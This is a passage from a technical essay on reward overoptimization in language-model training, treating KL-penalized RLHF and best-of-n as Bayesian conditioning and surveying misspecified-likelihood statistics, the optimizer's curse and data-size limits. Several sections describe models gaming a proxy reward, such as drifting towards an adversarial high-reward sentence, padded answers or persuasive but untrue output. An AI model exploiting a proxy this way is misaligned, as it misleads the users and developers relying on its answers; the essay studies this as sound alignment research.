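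The prior raises a similar difficulty. A commenter on Korbak's forum version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, objected that a model should give the answer that looks best in light of its beliefs, and that staying close to the original text distribution is "more of a hack". If variety is valuable, the commenter argued, the reward should include it. Another commenter replied that staying close to existing data is an important protection if human feedback will never be reliable on hard questions. Korbak thought the disagreement was about whether a language model is a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. The Bayesian account of overoptimization doesn't depend on the answer, because it uses only the formula for the policy.

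### What training reaches

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, or spreads it over several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the objective of maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. PPO without a penalty therefore has no finite-λ target, and any resemblance to a tilted policy must come from the path training takes before someone stops it.

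An idealized version of that path does consist of tilted policies. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the 2022 scaling study, noted in the discussion of Korbak's post that, with good tuning, PPO's limit on each update can replace the explicit penalty. If each update exactly maximized the proxy reward minus 1/η times the divergence from the previous policy, it would multiply that policy by exp(η r̂) and renormalize, so T updates would give the tilted policy with λ = ηT. In Bayesian terms, the posterior from each update becomes the prior for the next. If the variance of r̂ stays roughly constant, the divergence from π0 then grows as the square of T, as Gao and colleagues measured in PPO runs without a penalty.

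Other measurements from the same study show that PPO does not follow this path in practice. Among policies with the same average proxy reward, the tilted policy has the smallest KL divergence, since otherwise another policy would score higher on the penalized objective. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so its policies were well away from the optimum. The usual formula for best-of-n's divergence is an upper bound, so using the true value could only widen the gap.

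Fan says that PPO and similar algorithms optimize substitutes for the penalized objective, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls PPO "one approximate optimizer" of it. Sometimes the approximation fails altogether. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) adopt the Bayesian derivation in *SuperHF* but point out that it gives a loss function without a way to optimize it. In their sweeps over training settings, 37% of the conventional runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward.

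### Does conditioning differ from KL-penalized optimization?

This gap matters in a related dispute on the AI Alignment Forum, which began with a post by Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. A commenter, davidad, argued that filtering a model's outputs is safer than training on human feedback because filtering would preserve the correlation in ordinary text between sounding well reasoned and being correct. In davidad's view, reinforcement learning would break that correlation to produce whatever people approve of.

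Buck answered that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces the original distribution multiplied by a factor that favours approved answers, so it shouldn't break the correlation any more than best-of-n does. This is right for the exact optimum, because both methods reweight answers according to proxy reward alone. Answers with the same proxy reward keep the relative probabilities they had under π0, so the average gold reward at that score stays the same too. The two methods can differ only in how much probability they give to each score.

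That difference can be large. LawrenceC, another commenter, imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100 and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 yields the adversarial one about once in 10,000 draws. If the reference policy gives every sentence the same probability, the adversarial sentence takes half of the tilted policy's probability at λ ≈ 0.00014, when the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst. The adversarial sentence therefore takes over before the tilt can do much to favour better ordinary sentences. Best-of-n avoids this because it depends only on how the rewards rank, so the size of the extreme reward doesn't matter.

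Davidad's worry is stronger when training can't reach the tilted policy. Sam Marks described a model that blends three components: one favors answers that are both true and persuasive, one favors truth alone, and one favors persuasiveness alone. The proxy measures only persuasiveness. Filtering the blend for persuasive answers also raises average truthfulness. But if training can adjust only the proportions of the blend, and the persuasion-only component is the most persuasive, training gives that component all the weight and truthfulness falls to zero. Paul Christiano replied that, with a KL penalty, this mismatch can arise only because the model cannot represent the distribution that conditioning would produce. Marks doubted that his example explains the overoptimization seen in practice, because best-of-n also overoptimizes.

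The available measurements only weakly support davidad's argument. Buck cited Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward follows a similar curve against proxy reward under PPO and best-of-n. PPO's extra divergence evidently did little to weaken the relationship between the two scores, at least in that experiment.

### Which theorems carry over

Results that require only a prior multiplied by an exponential apply unchanged to the exact tilted policy. These include the identities for proxy reward and KL divergence and the concentration on the highest-reward answer. The 2019 paper on generalized posteriors proves concentration for distributions proportional to a prior times exp(−n f_n), where f_n need not come from a probability model. Setting n = λ and f_n = −r̂ gives the tilted policy. The paper's normal approximations don't transfer as readily, because they require a continuous parameter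 and texts are discrete. The exponential-tilt results also hold for best-of-n, with log u in place of r̂ and n − 1 in place of λ.

Theorems about independent samples apply to a tilted policy only by analogy. They describe how averages of random data converge as the sample grows, how often a posterior's credible regions contain the correct value, and which parameter value gives the distribution closest to the true data distribution. A tilted policy involves no random data and has no true distribution over answers to approach. The theorems can apply directly to the posterior over reward functions, because it is based on collected data.

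## Where does a posterior go when its likelihood is wrong?

Statisticians have proved for many models that a posterior with a wrong likelihood settles on the pseudo-true parameter, the value closest to the truth in KL divergence, as the example of answers A and B suggested. But the posterior can be far too confident about that value, which can be a poor guide to what the user wants to know. In some models, the posterior takes a very long time to reach it.

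### A coin with two permitted biases

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate the basic behaviour with a coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, but the model allows only two values for the probability of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. Both are wrong, and their divergences from the truth are:

- for 0.8: 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) = 0.105 nats
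- for 0.2: 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) = 0.382 nats

The pseudo-true parameter is therefore 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Heads outnumber tails by 0.2 per flip on average, so the log odds grow by 0.2 log 4 = 0.277 nats per flip, which equals the gap between the two divergences. If the two values start equally likely, 100 flips with 60 heads give odds of 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one.

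The same reasoning works for any model with independent observations. The log of the posterior odds between two parameter values is the log of the prior odds plus one term per observation. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches the difference between the two divergences. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write the result as

posterior(θ) ≈ prior(θ) · exp(−n [d(θ) − d*]),

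where d(θ) is the divergence at θ and d* is the smallest divergence in the model. This has the same form as the tilted policy. The prior only delays the outcome. Even if the prior odds were 1,000 to one in favour of 0.2, about 25 flips would be enough on average to make the odds even.

More flips can make the forecasts worse. With equal prior probabilities, the forecast before the first flip is a 50% chance of heads, 10 percentage points below the true 60%. After thousands of flips the forecast is 80%, which is 20 points too high, and further flips won't correct it. The posterior probability of 0.8 is then almost exactly 1, but only relative to the other candidate, 0.2. Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking a fitted model by simulating data from it, because posterior probabilities can't reveal a fault that all the candidates share. That check would easily expose the error here, since a coin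 with a bias of 0.8 would almost never give as few as 60 heads in 100 flips.

Misspecification can also make the posterior concentrate more slowly. After 50 flips, there is about a 10% chance that heads don't outnumber tails, in which case the posterior doesn't favour 0.8. If the true bias were 0.8, that chance would be below 1 in 10,000.

### What the theorems guarantee

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior eventually stays within a set called the asymptotic carrier. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains that this set contains the parameter values with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. If there is only one such value, the posterior converges to it. Berk showed by example that if there are several, the posterior need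 not converge to any fixed distribution over them.

If the coin is fair, the values 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from the truth, at 0.223 nats each, and the log odds between them follow a random walk. In about a third of runs of 10,000 flips, one side of the coin leads by at least 100, and the posterior then favours one of two equally bad values by more than 10⁶⁰ to one. If the flips continue, the lead will eventually return to zero and the posterior to even odds. Grünwald and van Ommen mention a conjecture that this effect explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

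A near-tie behaves much like a tie for a long time. If the true bias is 0.505, then 0.8 is closer to it than 0.2 is, but after 10,000 flips the posterior still has about a 16% chance of favouring 0.2, often by enormous odds.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters and derived how fast the posterior concentrates. Their main theorem requires that the prior give enough probability to distributions close to the pseudo-true one and that the model not be too complex. They measure complexity by the number of groups of distributions needed to cover the model, where the data must be able to distinguish each group from the pseudo-true distribution. Under these conditions, the posterior concentrates at roughly the rate expected from a correct model of the same complexity. For ordinary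 models with a fixed number of parameters, its distance from the pseudo-true value shrinks like 1/√n. For a flexible model built from mixtures of normal distributions, they obtained a slightly slower rate of log n/√n.

A wrong likelihood is sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the true relationship between inputs and outputs.

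### The wrong width

A posterior can be centred correctly and still misstate its own uncertainty. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that in smooth models with finitely many parameters the posterior approaches a normal distribution. Its centre is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which approaches the pseudo-true parameter θ*, and its covariance is

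V⁻¹ / n,

where V is the second derivative of the KL divergence at θ*. If someone repeated the whole study many times with new data, however, the maximum-likelihood estimate would vary with covariance

V⁻¹ D V⁻¹ / n,

where D measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood at θ* varies from one observation to the next. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹. When the model is correct, D equals V and the two formulas agree. When it is wrong, they generally differ.

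In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model assumes that observations are normal with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, but their true standard deviation is σ. The 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate. To contain the true mean in 95% of studies, it would have to extend 1.96σ/√n.

| True standard deviation σ | Share of 95% credible intervals that contain the true mean |
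|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 16% |

These percentages don't depend on n. More data shrink the interval and the real error at the same rate, so an interval that is too narrow by a factor of three remains too narrow by that factor. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) adds that Bayesian inference also loses its usual guarantee of optimality for large samples, because the posterior variance no longer matches the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can achieve.

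The same thing can happen with preference data. Suppose a dataset contains every human comparison four times, and the likelihood treats the copies as independent judgements. The posterior over reward functions will be half as wide as it should be, as in the row for σ = 2. Near-copies, such as several judgements that reflect one labeller's quirk, would also make the posterior too narrow, but by less. In both cases, a method that penalizes uncertain rewards would penalize them too little.

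### Closest in KL can be far from what matters

Hoff and Wakefield (2012), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, point out that the pseudo-true parameter is often what researchers want to estimate. In the normal example above, it is the true mean whatever the value of σ. They therefore keep it as the target and correct the posterior's width by building the likelihood from the sandwich covariance.

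In other problems, the pseudo-true value differs from the quantity of interest. Suppose that 99% of observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the other 1% are recording errors equal to 100. A model that assumes a single normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has a pseudo-true mean of 1. That is the correct average of all the observations, but someone who wants the typical valid measurement needs 0. With 10,000 observations, the 95% credible interval extends only 0.02 on either side of the estimate, so it almost never contains 0. It usually excludes 1 as well, because the overall standard deviation is about 10, as in the last row of the table.

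Jewson traces this sensitivity to the logarithm in the KL divergence. The penalty for an observation is minus the log of the probability the model assigns it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A few observations with nearly zero probability under the model can therefore determine which parameter is closest.

KL divergence can also give too little weight to errors on rare cases, which matters more for reward models. In an invented example, padded answers appear in one comparison out of every 1,000. People choose the padded answer 12% of the time, and in all other comparisons they choose the first answer 60% of the time. Compare two imperfect reward models:

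- The first is exactly right about ordinary comparisons but predicts that people will choose the padded answer 88% of the time. Its average divergence is 0.0015 nats.
- The second is exactly right about padded answers but predicts 63% instead of 60% for ordinary comparisons. Its average divergence is 0.0019 nats.

If these are the only two candidates, the posterior will concentrate on the first model given unlimited data. That model better predicts comparisons like those in the dataset, but it is a very poor target for an optimizer, which will move towards padded answers until they are no longer rare. A real reward model could have the same problem if it were not flexible enough to get both kinds of comparison right.

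Gelman and Shalizi point out that the closest parameter values may be inaccurate for the quantities of scientific interest and may not even give the best predictions. The harm can range from none to severe, depending on how the model is wrong and what someone wants to learn from it.

### A posterior that prefers the wrong model

The theorems describe a limit, and the posterior can behave badly for a long time before reaching it. Grünwald and van Ommen found this in linear regression. Their model predicts an output from up to 50 inputs and assumes constant noise variance. The prior covers versions of the model with different numbers of inputs.

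A fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, all the inputs and the output were zero. On tails, the inputs were random and the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/20. Of the available models, the closest to the true distribution in KL divergence uses those four inputs with the correct coefficients and assumes a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of point. This model is wrong only about the noise, and it also gives the lowest squared prediction error.

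The posterior nevertheless favoured models with far too many inputs. Over the first 100 or so data points, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model, and it overestimated its accuracy. It recovered with more data, but recovery took much longer when the model allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. The extra inputs did no harm when Grünwald and van Ommen generated data with constant noise, which made the model correct.

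Grünwald and van Ommen say their experiments suggest, but do not prove, that the posterior would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that this kind of permanent failure can occur in a more artificial classification problem.

Most of the other priors they tried also failed, as did standard non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including most forms of cross-validation. SafeBayes, their method for learning from the data how much to weaken the likelihood, performed well. However, they describe their test data as "evilly chosen", and the failure was less severe when the easy points varied slightly instead of being exactly zero. They leave open how often real data cause the same failure.

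### Why mixtures cause the trouble

A set of probability distributions is convex if every mixture of its members also belongs to the set. The two-value coin model is not convex, because a mixture with two-thirds of its weight on 0.8 and one-third on 0.2 gives heads a probability of 60%, which neither member does. Allowing every bias from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the model convex and removes the problem.

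Filling in the gaps between parameter values is not enough for regression, because a mixture of normal distributions is generally not normal. A Bayesian forecast averages over the posterior, so it is such a mixture and can differ greatly from every individual model. In the experiments, the mixture forecast the points at zero very precisely, which raised its log-likelihood by more than its poor forecasts elsewhere lowered it. It therefore had a higher log-likelihood than the closest single model but a much worse squared error.

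Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression. It is also a sign that something is wrong. After about 90 observations, the mixture's advantage over the best single model was so large that it had a probability below e⁻³⁰ under the model and prior.

In a convex model, no mixture of members can be closer to the truth than the closest member, because the mixture is a member too. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that a convex model has at most one closest distribution, apart from differences that the data could never reveal. Convexity also makes the conditions for concentration easier to satisfy. But a convex version of ordinary regression would have to let the noise follow any mixture of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

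The Bradley-Terry model isn't convex either. Suppose that for half of all labellers, answer A has a reward 2 higher than B, and B has a reward 2 higher than C, while the other half choose at random. Overall, people prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. Any single set of rewards that matches those two figures implies that people prefer A to C 83% of the time, but the real figure is 74%. The guarantees for convex models therefore don't apply to reward models of this type.

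The experiments demonstrated hypercompression only for regression, so they don't show that reward models suffer from it. Standard practice is to fit a single reward function, without forming a mixture over the posterior. This may not be much protection, because in one of Grünwald and van Ommen's examples the single best-fitting curve overfitted even more than the Bayesian average.

### How small an error can matter

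Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, asked how much a posterior can change when the model changes only slightly. With a small number of possible outcomes, the posterior changes little. Suppose a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the unfair coin is 91%. If the supposedly fair coins actually land tails 51% of the time, the correct probability is 93%.

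Continuous measurements can behave very differently. Owhadi and colleagues consider one observation, 0.5, from an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, and two almost identical models. The models differ only in a narrow interval around 0.5, where the second divides the probability by about a billion unless the parameter is at least 0.999. Before the observation, both models put the mean of the unknown distribution at about 0.5. Afterwards, the first still gives 0.5, but the second gives a value close to 1, because only parameters above 0.999 make the observation at all likely. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, provided the measurement is precise enough to fall inside it.

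They also prove a more general result. Suppose a statistician specifies prior beliefs about any finite number of a distribution's moments (its mean, its average square and so on) but leaves the rest open. If the measurements are precise enough, some priors consistent with those beliefs put the posterior estimate of the mean near 0 and others put it near 1, however many observations there are.

One objection is that nobody would choose a model with a gap exactly where the data fall. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in this kind of sensitivity analysis always depends on the data. They also argue that learning and robustness conflict. If every candidate model gave the data the same probability, the posterior would be perfectly stable, but only because it would always equal the prior. A companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), remarks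 that the problem is more general and does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods.

These results concern the worst possible prior, so they don't predict what an ordinary analysis will do. They are probably less of a concern for preference data, because each comparison has only two outcomes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap would have to be about 21 for a choice to have a one-in-a-billion probability.

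### The present state of the field

Much of the research on Bayesian inference with wrong models, which Jewson describes as new and fast-moving, starts by defining the posterior in a way that doesn't require any parameter value to be true. The posterior is the distribution over parameters that minimizes the average negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from the prior. For anyone who accepts that trade-off, the posterior is a reasonable answer even if the likelihood is wrong. The tilted policy solves the same kind of trade-off.

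Statisticians have used this freedom in two ways. Some change the likelihood's weight, which widens or narrows the posterior, although a single weight generally can't correct the width for every parameter. Others replace the log-likelihood with a loss less sensitive to outliers, which changes the value the posterior concentrates on.

Jewson notes that a better model would remove many of these problems, and that flexible methods, including machine learning, can provide one. But even a very complex model can be misspecified.

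## Does overoptimization need a wrong model, or only too little data?

Too little data can cause overoptimization even when the model is correct. The gold reward falls on average only if the proxy ranks some answers differently from the best estimate the data allow. A wrong model does this, but so can a correct model if developers ignore how uncertain its scores are. Collecting more comparisons reduces that uncertainty but doesn't correct a wrong model.

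### Why a calibrated proxy is safe to optimize

Let D stand for the comparisons and anything else the developer knows about the gold reward. Suppose the proxy is the correct posterior mean,

r̂(y) = E[g(y) | D],

which is the average gold reward of answer y over everything that could be true given D. Suppose also that the policy depends only on D. Then the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward:

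E[Σ π(y|D) g(y)] = E[Σ π(y|D) E[g(y)|D]] = E[Σ π(y|D) r̂(y)].

The first step holds because the policy's probabilities are fixed given D, so averaging over the remaining uncertainty changes only g. The second step uses the definition of r̂. Aouad and colleagues prove this identity in an appendix, as a step toward a result about data size.

For any D, the mean proxy reward of the tilted policy never falls as λ grows, as derived earlier. Best-of-n has the same property as n grows. The expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward, so it can't fall either.

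The expected gold reward can't fall as λ increases if r̂ is an increasing function of the posterior mean, even when the proxy has the wrong scale. The rate of change equals the covariance between r̂ and the posterior mean, which can't be negative when both rank the answers in the same order. An expected decline therefore shows that the proxy ranks some answers in a different order from the posterior mean. The published identity doesn't include these steps, but they follow directly from the formula for the tilted policy.

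A calibrated proxy can still lead to a decline in gold reward on a particular prompt. In the earlier example, the padded answer had a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of −2. Suppose instead that such answers have a gold reward of −2 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half, and the developer can't tell which prompts are which. A proxy reward of 2 is then correct on average. At λ = 4, the mean gold reward is −0.94 on the first half of the prompts and 4.20 on the second. The average across all prompts is 1.63, the same as the mean proxy reward.

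The expectation is taken over every gold reward that the developer had reason to think possible, whereas most experiments use one gold model and average over prompts. A single measured decline could therefore be bad luck, if that gold model happened to score responses unusually. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the declines that several groups have measured with different gold scores.

### Disappointment without decline

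Decision analysts know a related problem as the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the forum entry *Optimizer’s curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high. With 30 options, it is about 2 too high, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

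This happens because estimates can be unbiased without being calibrated. Unbiased estimates average out to the true value among options that share that true value. But someone making a decision sees only the estimates, so they need calibrated ones, which means that among options with the same estimate, the true values average out to that estimate. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean.

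Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. In the example with three worthless options, the choice does no harm. A plot would show the proxy reward rising and the gold reward staying flat.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin simulated a large gap of this kind in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026). They generated data on refugees and their host cities in which no assignment could raise expected employment. They then trained models to predict employment and used the predictions to choose assignments. The same kind of model predicted gains of about 60% from these assignments, all of them spurious. A widening gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore weak evidence that the gold reward is falling.

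### How too little data can cause a decline

When every estimate is equally noisy, the Bayesian correction shrinks them all by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged, so choosing by the raw estimate gives the same result as choosing by the posterior mean. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. This is likely with reward models because their training data cover some kinds of answer much better than others.

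In an invented example, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The training data cover 90% of answers well, and the scores for those answers have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The data cover the other 10% thinly, and the errors there have a standard deviation of 3. All the scores are unbiased.

| Raw score | Share of such answers with little coverage | Average gold reward |
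|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.64 |
| 5 | over 99% | 0.51 |

The average gold reward peaks at a score of about 2.5, because most answers that score much higher got their scores through error. Above a score of 5, it slowly rises again, since even a very noisy score is slightly informative. The correct posterior mean is 0.8 times the score for a well-covered answer and 0.1 times the score for a poorly covered one, so it ranks a well-covered answer that scores 2 above a poorly covered one that scores 10.

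The model in this example is correct. The mistake is to treat a point estimate as a posterior mean, and more data would correct it. With 100 times as many comparisons of every kind, the errors would be a tenth as large, and answers with a score of 4 would have an average gold reward of 3.9.

*AISC team report*, written by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, has a more extreme version. Each action has its own noise level, drawn from an exponential distribution, so there is no limit to how noisy an estimate can be. As the proxy value increases, the expected true value rises at first, but at very high proxy values it falls back towards the average for all actions. Someone who knew the noise distribution would therefore choose an action with a moderate proxy value.

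Standard reward models are point estimates, so the humps that researchers have measured could come from too little data, even if the likelihood was right. Penalizing uncertain rewards, as Yang and colleagues do, addresses this cause directly if the uncertainty estimates are good.

### When the prior is wrong

An agent that maximizes expected value under correct beliefs already allows for the proxy's errors, which the camp's participants call "Bayes beats Goodhart". They doubt that any real agent could have such beliefs, because the exact calculation is usually infeasible and a prior is hard to specify. The prior also matters most for the actions that optimization favors, since these tend to lie where designers have little data.

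An agent with approximate beliefs is still maximizing a proxy for the correct expected value. Adding beliefs about how wrong those beliefs might be raises the same problem for the added beliefs. *AISC team report* expresses hope, though, that approximate Bayesian reasoning leaves a smaller gap than using the raw proxy would.

Bastani and colleagues show how a reasonable prior can mislead an optimizer. Suppose a refugee's outcome is b times some personal characteristic x, whether they live in city A or city B. Nearly all the past data come from B, so we can't tell from them whether x matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a method that pulls coefficients towards zero, therefore splits the effect equally between the two explanations. It correctly predicts an outcome of bx in B, but it predicts bx/2 in A, where the true outcome is also bx. A planner using this model would send everyone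 with a negative x to A and expect an average gain of about 0.2b per person, when the real gain is zero.

Ridge regression gives the posterior mean under a normal prior centred on zero. Under that prior, the two explanations are equally plausible, so splitting the effect between them is right on average, but that split is wrong if cities rarely matter. Enough data from A would correct the error, but more data from B would not. For a language model, the equivalent of A is the kind of text that appears only after optimization, so a larger dataset of ordinary answers might not help much.

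Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran into the same difficulty in online experiments. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, they note that Bayesian corrections depend on the choice of prior, arguably more so when people report only the winners.

### A wrong model with unlimited data

No amount of data will help if the model can't represent the truth, as another example from Bastani and colleagues shows. A treatment has a dose t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited noiseless data, spread evenly over all doses, but fits a straight line through the origin. The best line has a slope of 0.995 and an average squared error of only 0.003. Using this line, the analyst chooses a dose of 1 and predicts an outcome of 0.995, but the real outcome is 0.

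Bastani and colleagues consider only the dose with the highest prediction. Applying the exponential tilt to an even spread of doses gives the whole curve:

| λ | Mean outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

This is overoptimization without any sampling error. The line is accurate almost everywhere, so a random test set would reveal very little. Fitting a second line to new data as an independent check wouldn't help either, because the second line would be identical. The same applies to a second reward model with the same design and the same kind of labels.

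### How much reward a given number of comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on what any policy can gain from M comparisons. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. A policy may move at most K nats, on average, from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its expected gain in gold reward is then at most

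σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The minimum combines two limits, the first of which comes from the divergence. Shifting a normal distribution upwards by δ produces a divergence of δ²/(2σ²) nats, so a divergence of K nats allows a shift of σ√(2K). No other change to the distribution with the same divergence raises the mean further.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing any other response yields no expected gain, because the comparisons give no information about it. At best, the policy finds the relevant response in the dataset with the highest reward, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

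If p is 0.01, for example, the gain is at most 2.5σ with 1,000 comparisons, and a budget above 3.0 nats doesn't raise this limit. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9σ, and a budget above 7.6 nats doesn't raise it. A hundred times as much data thus raises the limit by less than 60%.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons, with the posterior mean as the proxy, can achieve a gain of the same order, with or without Bradley-Terry noise in the labels. By the identity above, a larger budget than the data support would then bring no benefit but do no harm. They warn that exceeding this budget risks overoptimization, but that risk comes from using a proxy that isn't a posterior mean, and the bound doesn't describe how far the gold reward would fall.

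### The evidence on data size

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes on labels from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300 comparisons per prompt. The proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

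For ten versions of the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the peak gold reward closely followed a + b√(log M), with constants a and b chosen to fit:

| Formula | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

R² is the share of the variation that the fitted curve accounts for. The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over a power of M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. If the two curves match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise in between. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better. With noiseless labels, √(log M) has a clearer and statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies. The theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards, but the rewards were skewed for all four prompts that the researchers examined in detail, so the good fit doesn't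 depend on that assumption holding exactly.

The researchers chose the best n using the gold reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The fitted curve therefore describes what a proxy could achieve if someone stopped optimizing at exactly the right point, and doesn't measure the damage from going further. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do.

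### What a lasting error would look like

If the model is wrong, more data eventually bring the proxy close to a fixed function that still differs from the gold reward. The peak gold reward then stops rising, at about 0.87 in the dose example, although a dose of 0.99 would give an outcome of 1. The decline after the peak also persists, so the mean outcome at λ = 1,000 stays at 0.10 no matter how many observations the analyst collects.

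By contrast, a decline caused only by sampling error should disappear as M grows, provided that the new comparisons cover the answers that optimization favours. The best test would therefore measure both the peak gold reward and the gold reward under strong optimization at a fixed n or λ.

The formula √(log M) has no ceiling, and Aouad and colleagues didn't need one to fit their results. But the formula grows so slowly that a ceiling just beyond the tested range would be easy to miss. Under the formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 30 million should produce 59% of the gain that came from increasing it from 600 to 300,000. A much smaller gain would suggest an error that more data won't remove.

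The proxies could have had one error that more data would not remove, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters may be unable to reproduce the judgements of one with 70 billion. But nothing in the setup gave them a wrong model of preferences. Labels either always favoured the answer with the higher gold reward or followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them. Noiseless labels don't strictly fit that formula, but they still rank the answers correctly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the value of data when the labels come from a single consistent judge, but it doesn't show what happens with human labels.

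### When labellers disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed what a reward model learns when its input omits something that affects people's choices, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions they received. They call this missing information hidden context.

Their main theorem assumes a reward model that can represent any function and is trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula then ranks the answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer wins against another answer. Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly.

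One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, is valuable to a minority and a slight nuisance to everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that including it is worth 20 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the other 80%. The average benefit is 3.2. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns a reward 1.39 lower for including it than for leaving it out.

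If the reference policy includes the information half the time, the average benefit starts at 1.6. It falls to 0.64 at λ = 1 and 0.01 at λ = 4. More data wouldn't change this, because the model already predicts the choices perfectly. The gold reward falls from the start here, so this error alone doesn't produce a hump, which also requires other answers that the proxy ranks correctly.

Disagreement does not always cause errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. Average benefit is also not always the right target, because it gives great weight to people with extreme preferences. The same researchers point out that catering to such people could be dangerous.

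They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. In the Pell Grant example, if the information were worth only 2 to low-income students, the average benefit would be −0.4, yet everyone would make the same choices. A correct Bayesian analysis would remain uncertain between this case and the original one. If the two were equally likely, the posterior mean would be 1.4, and the chatbot should include the information. So comparisons that can't settle the question needn't cause overoptimization on average, which comes instead from a likelihood that leaves out the possibility of disagreement.

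A different kind of data can help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of preferences among labellers, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers.

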